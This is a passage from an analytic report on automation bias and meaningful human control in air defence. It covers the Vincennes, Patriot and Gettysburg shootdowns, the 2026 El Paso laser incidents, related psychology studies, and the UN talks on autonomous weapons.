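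American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, and two of them (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft. That is a terrible rate, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the units shot down about one flight in 20,000. The other nine engagements were against ballistic missiles, none of which caused any damage. A crew trained to doubt every label the system gave might have saved the three airmen who were killed, but might also have let a missile through.

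### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About 290 people were aboard. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's recordings. Times are in UTC and distances in nautical miles.

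| Time | What the Aegis system recorded | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| About 06:47 | Aircraft at 900 feet, 47 miles away | Began tracking it |
| About 06:50 | One brief military code, associated with Iranian F-14 fighters | An operator announced an F-14 |
| About 06:52 | Climbing through 10,000 feet, 20 miles away | The captain held fire; radio warnings went unanswered |
| 06:53 to 06:54 | Still climbing | An operator repeatedly reported that it was descending |
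| 06:54:05 | Above 13,000 feet | The captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 13,500 feet, 8 miles away | Two missiles hit the airliner |

The airliner was also sending a civilian code throughout. The military code may have come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had aimed the query at the airfield and its range setting did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. The F-14 label therefore had some basis in a displayed code, even if that code came from a different aircraft. Nothing in the airliner's data supported the reported descent.

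The officer advising the captain on air threats could have seen the altitude rising on the readout in front of him. He relied on his colleagues instead, and later testified that he "had no reason to doubt them". The captain was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large shared screens could not show altitude as it changed.

Two senior officers reviewed the investigation and disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought it may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought it was unlikely to have decided the outcome, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered and could have attacked from 13,000 feet. Both considered the captain's decision to fire reasonable given the information he had. Crowe may be right that the captain would have fired anyway, but a correct altitude report would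 have been the best remaining argument for waiting.

The investigators never found a satisfactory explanation for the reported descent. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* suggests a mix-up over track numbers. The captain asked about the airliner by its old track number, 4474, but the system had merged its track with one from another ship and given it a different number. Number 4474 now belonged to an American jet that was descending. This would explain one false answer to the captain, but it explains less convincingly why an operator whose own display showed the climb repeatedly reported a descent.

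The frigate USS Sides was tracking the same airliner. Its captain saw a gradual climb and no emissions typical of an F-14, and correctly concluded that the aircraft was civilian. He didn't pass on his assessment because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its more advanced Aegis radar, had a better picture. Aegis did have good data, but he had overestimated how well the crew would interpret it.

### El Paso

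Much less is known about the first of the two laser incidents that closed Texas airspace in February 2026. *Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace* (Kim, Finley and colleagues, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the Pentagon had allowed Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the American border agency, to use an anti-drone laser. Michigan Public (2026) quoted an unnamed official who said that officers had fired at what they suspected was a cartel drone, but that it now appeared to have been a mylar party balloon.

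Other accounts differ. Aerospace News cites a CNN report of four balloons, while the Associated Press's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) states that the laser did not hit a target. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy publicly blamed a cartel drone for the closure and said the threat had been neutralised.

The Independent's *How a party balloon sparked a feud between the FAA and Pentagon* reports that the military had trained the border officers. Officials do not appear to have published what the sensors showed or whether any software labelled the object a drone. The officers may have accepted a false label, ignored a correct one or had no label at all, so El Paso can't be counted as a case of automation bias.

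The breakdown in coordination is better documented, though again largely through unnamed sources. The Independent reports that CBP had told the FAA it would use the laser during a ten-day window, but did not tell it about the shot. The FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss the laser's safety on 20 February, according to DW. The FAA instead closed the airspace on the night of 10 February, announcing that the closure would last ten days, and reopened it within hours. ASIS International points out that the ten days would have ended just after the planned meeting. This suggests that the FAA chose the length to strengthen its bargaining position more than to reflect the danger, but no official has confirmed this.

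About two weeks later, members of Congress said that the military had shot down one of CBP's drones with a laser. If the balloon reports are right, the first incident was a classification error (the object was not a drone) and the second was an identification error (the drone was friendly). A better camera might have prevented the first error, but preventing the second required a phone call or a shared list of flights.

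The Pentagon and the FAA agreed in March to test the lasers together (Ding, 2026, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*). In September, military officials said a border laser had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks (CBS News, 2026, *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*). An independent check of what the 11 objects were would make that figure more reassuring.

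### Why people accept, miss or imagine things

Automation bias takes two forms: following a machine's wrong advice, and overlooking a problem because the machine gives no alert. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested both with students watching instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students without an aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of the events that mattered. Those with a computer aid caught only 59 per cent of such events when the aid did not report them. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

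The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed wrong advice in this sense, but unlike the students, who had a fair chance to find the mistake, they had no reliable instrument to show them it was wrong. The crew also had an unanswered query, a weak radio link and only one minute to decide, so they were unlikely to find the mistake.

**Long watches** make operators less attentive. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why wartime radar operators missed submarines. He had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. They missed roughly 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Software now does most of this work by monitoring the sky and sounding an alarm. But the operator still has to notice what the software misses, and a miss may happen once in a month of night shifts.

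Having too much to do can be as harmful as having too little. During the airliner's seven minutes in the air, the captain of the Vincennes was also dealing with two groups of gunboats, a jammed gun, an Iranian patrol aircraft and his own helicopter. At one point the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books fell off the desks in the control room. It is hard to follow a rule to check every report in those conditions.

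People also tend to see what they expect. American intelligence had warned the Vincennes about a possible attack over the holiday weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Navy medical specialists who reviewed the case suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that once an operator is convinced that a fighter is attacking, the mind may reject data that don't fit.

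Most of these problems occurred together with faulty equipment aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg on 22 December 2024. Yemen's Houthi movement had fired drones and cruise missiles at an American carrier group in the Red Sea. The Gettysburg's crew mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier for cruise missiles and shot one down. Its two crew members ejected safely. A second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

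According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the people on watch didn't know that the ship's friend-or-foe equipment was not working properly. The ship's data link had been failing for weeks, and it had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed. Calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. Unlike the inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns, the Navy's investigation blamed the commander, whose decision it called "neither reasonable nor prudent", as Task & Purpose reports.

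People can also trust a machine too little when it gives many false alarms. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) told students that 25, 50 or 75 per cent of alarms would be genuine. Most students responded to about the percentage they had been told was genuine. At the imaginary base described earlier, where only one alarm in five was correct, a crew that behaved this way would respond to a fifth of the alarms. If they chose at random and the detector caught 95 per cent of hostile drones, they would respond to only 19 per cent of those drones. Real crews would probably do better, since they can look at each track and respond to the more suspicious alarms, but they may look less carefully after many false alarms from balloons.

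### Who trusts the advice?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied which people are most likely to over-trust a machine. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied the difficulty of the task and how competent they said the adviser was.

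People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, but this levelled off among people with the most background. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge overestimate their understanding. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected the answers.

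A short course on AI could therefore make soldiers more trusting before it makes them more careful. The experiment can't establish this, because it compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. The participants were also members of the public identifying pictures, without an approaching missile, a waiting commander or a pilot's life at stake. An air defence crew knows how its own system tends to behave, which is different from being generally familiar with AI.

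*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares automation bias and algorithm aversion (distrust of a machine's advice) in cadets at the U.S. Military Academy and in the general public. Cadets have military training, but most have never stood a watch at a missile battery. Accident inquiries cover people who have, but only on days when something went wrong. An experiment on working crews would need to count correct engagements and correct refusals as well as errors.

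### Remedies and the seconds they take

Most remedies add a step before the operator fires. Suppose it takes 2 seconds to read one value off a display, 5 to state a reason for firing, 10 to point a camera and look, and 30 to ask another unit. The table shows what remains of three decision times: 15 seconds for the drone detected at 3 kilometres in the previous section, 60 for the Tornado, and 135 for the same drone detected at 9 kilometres.

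| Extra step | Left from 15 s | Left from 60 s | Left from 135 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one value | 13 s | 58 s | 133 s |
| State a reason | 10 s | 55 s | 130 s |
| Look through a camera | 5 s | 50 s | 125 s |
| Ask another unit | None | 30 s | 105 s |
| All four | None | 13 s | 88 s |

On the Vincennes, about 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report that the aircraft was descending and the decision to fire. Reading the altitude would have taken perhaps two seconds. Crowe recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, which would have made that check almost unnecessary.

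#### Practice with wrong advice

Training adds no time to an engagement except for the extra checks it encourages. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the computer fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though the training did not remove the risk completely. The study was small and in a different field, but its result fits the Patriot case, in which crews had little practice at recognising false alarms. The Defense Science Board recommended confusing exercises that included surprises crews had not been briefed on.

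If a third of the labels in a training exercise are false, soldiers may learn to distrust a system that is right 99 times in 100. Instructors could instead tell crews the real error rate and concentrate the false labels in situations where the software is known to be weak, such as when a jet descends with a dead transponder.

A second person may be less of a safeguard than commanders hope, especially one who looks at the same screen and defers to the captain. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that two-person crews made as many automation bias errors as people working alone. Training people about the bias reduced the number who followed wrong advice, but it did not help them notice problems the machine had not flagged. The Navy also criticised the Gettysburg for a "lack of forceful backup", according to Janes.

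#### Showing uncertainty

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested 30 pilots in a simulator with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Pilots who could see how the aid's confidence changed over time stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a wrong response. This supports showing an air defence crew how the system's confidence in a drone label has changed, for example from 0.9 to 0.6 in the last ten seconds.

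Confidence scores don't help when the software gives a wrong identification a high score. The Tornado met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a score based on them might have been high. On the Gettysburg, a warning that the friend-or-foe equipment was unreliable would have been more useful than a confidence score, because the crew would have known not to treat a missing reply as evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

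#### A second sensor

A second sensor helps only to the extent that it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose each of two batteries wrongly reports a missile once in 100 passes by friendly aircraft. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000 passes. If half of each battery's errors come from a fault in their shared software, both will be wrong about once in 200. Agreement between the batteries then looks like strong confirmation to the command centre, but requiring it only halves the rate of false reports.

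Checking a detection against a source outside the system can be better than checking it against another radar. A party balloon drifts with the wind, so an operator can compare an object's speed and heading with the local weather reading. In a wind of 5 metres per second, a balloon travels 150 metres in 30 seconds, so watching for that long is usually enough to tell whether an object is drifting. The crew can often wait 30 seconds when the object is that slow. A slow drone flying downwind could pass for a balloon on this test, but an object that moves steadily across the wind is not a balloon.

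#### Requiring a reason

The evidence for requiring a reason before approval is indirect. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI system. Some had to choose before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately received the advice with an explanation. They also liked the system less, so a busy crew might look for ways round such a requirement.

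People can also give a false reason when one is required. An officer on the Vincennes could have given the false reason "descending and accelerating" without hesitation. The rule would need to require readings from the display, such as the current altitude and the altitude ten seconds earlier. Against a swarm, the crew would have to give one reason for the whole group.

#### Slower defaults

A default label determines how a crew treats an object that nobody has had time to examine. American forces in the Gulf had standing guidance to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so Flight 655 was a suspected attacker before anyone mentioned an F-14. Crist ordered a correction to that guidance after the shootdown. Changing a default label in advance takes no time during an engagement, but it may make a crew slower to respond to a real attack.

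The Tornado inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the object had been a missile, the same delay could have killed the crew.

Suppose a missile would kill ten soldiers at the battery and a mistaken shot would kill two airmen. Waiting lets the crew recognise eight friendly aircraft in ten, but raises the chance that a real missile gets through by 10 percentage points. If *p* is the chance that the object is a missile, waiting saves lives on average when:

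0.8 × 2 × (1 − *p*) > 0.1 × 10 × *p*

Waiting is the better choice whenever *p* is below about 0.62. If waiting raises the danger from a missile by 50 percentage points instead of 10, the threshold falls to 0.24. In the earlier example, the crew who counted the missing reply once put *p* at 0.20 and should wait in either case. If they counted it twice, they would put *p* at 0.93 and fire immediately.

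## What would make human control over this choice meaningful?

People approved the fatal shots over Kuwait, Iraq and the Gulf, so requiring human approval would have prevented none of them. Since 2013, campaigners, philosophers and governments have tried to work out what else a person needs before a use of force counts as that person's own, which is usually called meaningful human control. Most agree that the person needs some understanding of the situation, some time, and the power to stop the system. They disagree about how much understanding and time the person needs, and about whether the person can exercise control hours before the shot.

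### What the main accounts require

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013, when it asked the British government to commit to such control over *individual attacks*. Later that year it listed three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested this object, and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens. In 2014 the group added that someone who presses "fire" when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not control the attack in any real sense.

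Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, don't require a person to act at the moment of the attack. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they set two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between the person and the effect.
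- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Tracking depends on how the system would respond if the facts were different. Suppose a commander would hold fire if a school were having a sports day under the flight path. A system that tracks this reason would also hold fire, whether because a sensor detected the children or because a clerk had entered the date. A system that would fire anyway is not under the commander's control in this respect, even on days when the field is empty.

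The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has proposed limits on the weapon instead. Since 2021 it has asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the type of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which forces use them, such as allowing their use only where no civilians are present. It also wants a person to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

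The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", leaves the people who design, review and command each weapon to decide how much judgement is appropriate.

### Four cases

The accounts lead to different conclusions about whether human control is meaningful when an operator approves in three seconds, when a commander set up an automatic defence zone hours earlier, when software follows an intruder by itself, and when software filters out a real threat.

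| Case | Article 36 | Tracking and tracing | ICRC limits | American phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in three seconds | Fails, unless the operator already knew the situation | Fails if the operator would have approved a wrong label too | Do not apply, because a person triggers the attack | Probably met |
| Zone set hours earlier | Fails for each shot | Met while the settings still fit the commander's reasons | Met if the zone is small, brief, clear of civilians and supervised | Probably met in local defence |
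| Software follows an intruder | Does not apply until there is an attack | Met if it stops where a person would | Do not apply | Does not apply |
| Software filters out a threat | Does not apply | Fails if nobody knew how much it misses | Do not apply | Unclear, as nobody uses force |

#### Approval in three seconds

The length of the last step is by itself a poor measure of human control, because what an operator can do in that time depends on what they already know. Three seconds may be plenty for an operator who has watched a track for two minutes, listened to the radio and seen a munition on the camera, but an operator who has just looked up at a red symbol only has time to read one value off the display.

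A better measure is how often approval changes the result. Suppose the software recommends 100 shots, 90 at attackers and ten at harmless objects. A hurried operator refuses one of the ten and, by mistake, one of the 90. The system then fires at 89 attackers and nine harmless objects instead of 90 and ten. An official description would truthfully say that a human approved every shot, even though the human made almost no difference.

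In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop" and compare its use to greenwashing, because it makes a system sound safe without showing what the person contributes. They want anyone who meets the phrase to ask what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. They cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Where the AI was better than the person, adding the person tended to lower performance. The studies didn't cover missile crews, but they suggest that a hurried approval may add least where the classifier is best.

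The criticism of the word "loop" is weaker for air defence. Wilson and colleagues trace the word to engineering diagrams in which sensor readings flow to a controller and commands flow back to a machine. They argue that most decision software has no such return path, but a radar-guided gun does have one. The term is still useful for showing whether the gun waits for permission, but a buyer should also ask how often operators refuse it.

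#### A zone set hours earlier

Suppose a commander prepares for an hour and, at 6 p.m., turns on the automatic zone described earlier, which covers low, fast objects flying towards the fuel store. The gun fires at 11 p.m. Nobody took a positive action to start that particular attack, so the zone fails Article 36's test unless "attack" means the whole evening's defence. That reading is possible, but it weakens the test considerably, because a long period of defence would then need no more human control than a short one.

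Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the UN talks on autonomous weapons, asked governments whether people can exercise control "in a more indirect manner", before the system selects a target. Reaching Critical Will reported his question in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

Tracking gives the most useful answer here because it depends on whether the settings still match the commander's reasons at 11 p.m. The speed limit is a rough way to exclude helicopters and light aircraft, and it fails when a fast friendly jet returns low with a damaged radio. The gun would fire at that jet even though the commander would not, so the commander has lost control without anyone changing a setting. A supervisor who knows about the jet can restore control, but only by intervening before the gun fires.

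The tracing condition is easier to meet when the commander sets a zone in advance than when an operator hurriedly approves a shot, because the commander had an hour to learn what the gun does. An operator with three seconds may understand much less about the shot, despite being closer to it.

#### Following without permission

Suppose an unarmed follower drone takes off by itself and trails a quadcopter that is flying at 15 metres per second towards a national border 2 kilometres away. The quadcopter reaches the border in 133 seconds. If nobody has programmed the border into the follower, it crosses too, and a military aircraft has entered another country without anyone choosing to send it there. The American directive exempts unarmed platforms, and the other accounts of control over weapons do not apply yet because no weapon is involved.

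The gap matters more when the follower carries a net, as the A1-Falke does. The rules on force begin to apply when someone releases the net, but by then the software may have led both aircraft over a crowd or into the path of an airliner. The operator still has a choice, but a worse one than at take-off. Tracking covers the earlier stage because it depends on whether the follower turns back wherever the commander would have turned it back.

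#### The threat nobody saw

Suppose a technician makes the classifier described earlier stricter about what it labels hostile, so that it misses one hostile drone in eight instead of one in twenty. If one of the missed drones then destroys a parked fighter, it does so without the defending side's machines using force or anyone approving anything. An account of human control that covers only attacks would therefore leave out the technician's decision, which let the drone through.

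Although nobody can control each discarded echo, a person can control the setting that determines which echoes are discarded. A commander who has seen the miss rate, weighed it against the harm from false alarms and formally approved the setting meets the tracing condition. The technician, who may not know what is parked on the apron, doesn't. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) makes a similar point about drone swarms in disaster response, where operators see data that the system has already filtered, scored and prioritised. Longo argues that control requires people to be able to understand, contest and answer for what a system does, but an operator can't contest a track that never appeared.

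### Does it matter if nobody is aboard?

Most of the case for meaningful human control concerns killing people, whereas a drone has no life to lose. The argument for a lower standard runs roughly as follows:

1. People must control force because a machine shouldn't decide to kill a person, and because a machine may fail to recognise a civilian or a soldier who is surrendering.
2. A drone cannot die, surrender or be a civilian.
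3. So a machine may stop a drone without the control that an attack on people would require.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and radars, from objects that become military through their use. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may carry schoolchildren by noon, whereas a missile remains a military object. Autonomous weapons that attack only missiles therefore carry a much lower risk of hitting something protected.

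Under the ICRC's distinction, a one-way attack drone such as the Geran belongs with the missile. A shop-bought quadcopter is closer to the bus, since the same model may be used to film a wedding or to direct artillery. The distinction therefore supports automatic fire at Gerans much better than automatic fire at quadcopters.

#### The aircraft may have people in it

An aircraft classified as unmanned may be carrying people. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq, an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed all 176 people on board. According to Iran's civil aviation authority, the unit had moved and its crew had not realigned the radar, which was off by 107 degrees. An aircraft climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be arriving from a direction where no airliner should have been.

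A short calculation shows how small a doubt is enough to change the decision. Suppose a drone attack would kill five people if nobody fires, and an airliner would carry 150. Let *q* be the chance that the track is an airliner. Firing costs 150*q* lives on average, and holding fire costs 5(1 − *q*). Firing is the better choice only when:

*q* < 5 / 155, or about 3.2 per cent

This objection hardly applies to a quadcopter hovering at 100 metres, for which *q* is practically zero, but it applies fully to fast tracks. The jet-powered drones over the Black Sea flew at about 125 metres per second, or 243 knots, and many countries let airliners fly at up to 250 knots below 10,000 feet, so speed alone is not enough to tell them apart. The fastest drones leave a person the least time to decide, and software could most easily confuse them with airliners.

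#### People below, and states behind

A quadcopter flying at 15 metres per second, 100 metres up, takes about 4.5 seconds to fall if a jammer or a bullet stops its motors, and travels up to 68 metres forwards as it falls (ignoring air resistance). Somebody has to know what is on the ground along that path. The Romanian pilots held fire over inhabited ground for a similar reason, although their targets had no crew.

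Letting a machine shoot down a foreign state's drone in peacetime also gives it a diplomatic decision that normally belongs to a minister. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, over the Gulf. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian targets, then cancelled them minutes before they were due to begin. He said he had learnt that about 150 people might die, which would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to shoot at a crewed American aircraft nearby. The absence of a crew therefore made the incident less dangerous, but the two governments still came close to exchanging fire.

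#### Force that isn't meant to kill

Governments argued for years about whether the word "lethal" should limit the UN talks. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, a few states including China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it, while most wanted to delete it. The compromise draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), kept the word but removed much of its effect. A weapon still counts if a force can use it only to damage objects or to injure. (The initials stand for the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems.)

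The draft's description therefore covers an automatic gun that shoots only at drones, although the draft leaves room to exclude certain types of system later. A jammer is a harder case, because it may cause no damage or injury unless the jammed drone falls on someone. The draft covers "weapons", and governments could reasonably disagree about whether a radio transmitter is one.

The argument that drones carry no crew does justify a lower standard of human control in some places. Automatic fire against slow drones over open water in wartime gives up very little control that matters. Near an airport or a town, or in peacetime, the objections to the argument are strong enough that a person should still make the decision or set tight limits on it in advance. Non-lethal force somewhat strengthens the case for automation, because catching the wrong drone in a net would require an apology and perhaps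 a replacement drone, whereas firing a missile at the wrong aircraft may kill many people.

### Has practice already worn control down?

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, researchers on international security, argued in 2021 that governments were losing control over existing weapons while debating control over future ones. Their report *Meaning-less Human Control*, which the campaign group Drone Wars UK published with the University of Southern Denmark, catalogues automated and autonomous features in 28 air defence systems. It also examines the best-known failures: the Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and the Ukrainian airliner near Tehran.

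They found that automation had changed operators from active controllers into passive supervisors. To supervise well, an operator has to understand how the system reaches its results, know what else is in the sky, and have time to question a recommendation. In their view, air defence crews often met none of these conditions. Their remaining job was small but close to impossible, because after hours of doing nothing they had to spot an error within seconds in calculations they couldn't see.

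Bode and Watts also argue that a few seconds of supervision came to seem normal as armed forces bought faster systems one at a time and trained crews to keep up. No government announced that this was enough. A diplomat who later asks for meaningful control may be told that existing air defences already provide it, and a low standard then becomes the model for new weapons.

Bode and Watts's cases support their description of operators better than the claim that automation caused the failures. The Patriot's software did produce a false label, but on the Vincennes the computer had the correct altitude and people misreported it. The crew near Tehran had a misaligned radar, and the launcher that destroyed Flight 17 apparently lacked the surveillance radar that normally gives such a unit a wider view. More human control would hardly have helped without better information. Bode and Watts also chose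 failures, so their cases can't show how often supervision works.

Defenders of these systems reply that they save lives, and the Patriots' record against ballistic missiles in 2003 supports this claim. One ballistic missile hitting a crowded camp can kill far more people than the three airmen who died. This is a strong argument against switching the automation off, but a weaker one against Bode and Watts, because the relevant comparison is with the same Patriots operated by crews who knew which labels the software often got wrong. Teaching crews about those errors would not have delayed any launch at a ballistic missile.

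### Command instead of control

If people can't supervise each shot, one response is to stop requiring them to. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) regard meaningful human control as a limiting idea that assumes simple machines and a person who micromanages them. They argue that as machines become more capable, the human role moves from control to command.

The distinction between command and control comes from Australian military doctrine. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, makes decisions and leads. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders. Under "mission command", which NATO has adopted as its general approach, a commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, then trusts subordinates to decide how to achieve it. A commander at the air base might order a system to protect the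 fuel store until midnight and accept no risk to civilian aircraft, without specifying a speed or height.

This describes the automatic defence zone better than an account in which control depends on someone pressing a button to approve each shot. Senior commanders have always been responsible for shots they didn't personally approve, as a battalion commander is for those fired by the 500 soldiers under their command.

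But mission command relies on the subordinate's judgement in situations the order doesn't cover. A lieutenant who has been told to accept no risk to civilian aircraft, and who sees a medical helicopter coming the wrong way, knows what the commander would want. The lieutenant can also refuse an unlawful order and stand trial for obeying one. A gun can do none of this, so the commander has to anticipate the helicopter or leave someone in place who will notice it. Hepworth and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty, since they rate machines "yes and no" on several principles of mission command.

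They are also a little unfair to the idea they want to replace, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't ask for micromanagement. Their tracking condition would be a sensible test of whether a machine has followed a commander's intent. Without some such test, "command" could become another term that reassures people even when the machine hasn't done what the commander intended.

#### Omand's coded limits

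David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, wants to build more of the commander's judgement into the machine. In 2014 he chaired a University of Birmingham commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could tell civilians from combatants or judge whether an attack was proportionate. He has since changed his mind, according to a report by the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg on an interview he gave to the Guardian.

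Omand argues that where seconds matter, people will inevitably supervise systems without approving each action, so the choice is between fast weapons with or without moral limits. He proposes to break the decision down into six variables. Before a mission, a person rates the importance of each and sets limits, such as the expected proportion of civilians near the target. An "adaptive moral control layer" then applies those settings during the mission. Omand thinks this could produce ethically better results than people do under pressure. He has held senior posts in defence companies and advises an investment firm, so he may have a commercial interest in the idea, though that doesn't show he is wrong.

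Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, called the position ridiculous and dangerous. He said AI only processes data and cannot judge whether a death is proportionate to a military advantage.

For air defence, Omand has a better case than Cole allows. The scoring formula described earlier already contained moral judgements in the values it gave to each site. Omand's proposal would at least make a named person choose such numbers for each mission, and a lawyer or a senior officer could question them. A machine can apply a rule such as "hold fire if more than two people are within 70 metres of the expected crash site" without understanding why the rule matters.

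Software that enforces coded limits can't detect that a rule has stopped making sense or that its inputs are wrong. If a population map shows an empty field where a market has opened, the gun will still fire, and its record will show that it stayed within its limits. The same applies to the misaligned radar near Tehran, since a moral layer that receives the label "cruise missile" has no basis for taking account of the 176 people on board the airliner. Coded limits would probably reduce the harm from bad rules and hurried decisions, but they would do little about bad identification, which caused most of the disasters in air defence.

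### Where the UN talks stand

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026, an expert group chaired by Robert in den Bosch met formally for 30 days to work on "elements of an instrument", a phrase that left open whether the result would be a treaty.

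Its December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. States should provide this by, among other things:

- keeping the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
- limiting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements";
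- preventing the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
- making sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself;
- keeping it within a defined perimeter and using it only against military objects.

An automatic defence zone could meet every item on this list. The limit on the number of engagements is particularly useful for air defence, and none of the four accounts states it so directly. If the gun needs a person's approval again after firing at three tracks, a faulty classifier can cause at most three mistaken engagements before someone checks.

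The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the report still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes, and the final version drops references to ethical considerations, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covers only the law of war, whereas earlier drafts referred to international law in general.

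The removal of the word "reliability" matters for drone defence, because a commander can hardly anticipate the effects of a classifier with an unknown error rate. The text still requires an understanding of the system's anticipated effects, which may partly make up for the removal. Because of its narrower legal scope, the text wouldn't cover a police force in Los Angeles or a peacetime base in Virginia, and most uncertain cases involving quadcopters arise in places like these.

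On the last day, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, In den Bosch recorded how the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon. The description applies to a system based on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A gun with an automatic mode would therefore seem to qualify even if its crew normally approved each shot. He also said that a "specific group of targets" means one that people themselves have identified, such as a particular formation. The American directive makes much the same distinction between a chosen group and a general type of target.

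#### Supporters and opponents

Hardly any government rejects human control outright, but governments disagree about what it requires and whether to put that in a treaty. Turkey stated for the record that references to control create no new legal standard and don't require "constant direct human control". Russia called human control important for compliance with the law but wanted each state to choose its form, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. These positions appear in the United Nations' transcript of the September preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and in the transcript of the expert group's last day.

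At the preparatory meeting, Austria said humans must always remain in control and complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. It wanted the convention's members to start negotiating a protocol. Britain welcomed the report and asked for a new mandate with broad support, but did not call for a binding treaty. China said it supported both continuing to develop rules and adopting a mandate that everyone could accept.

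The review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries favoured binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

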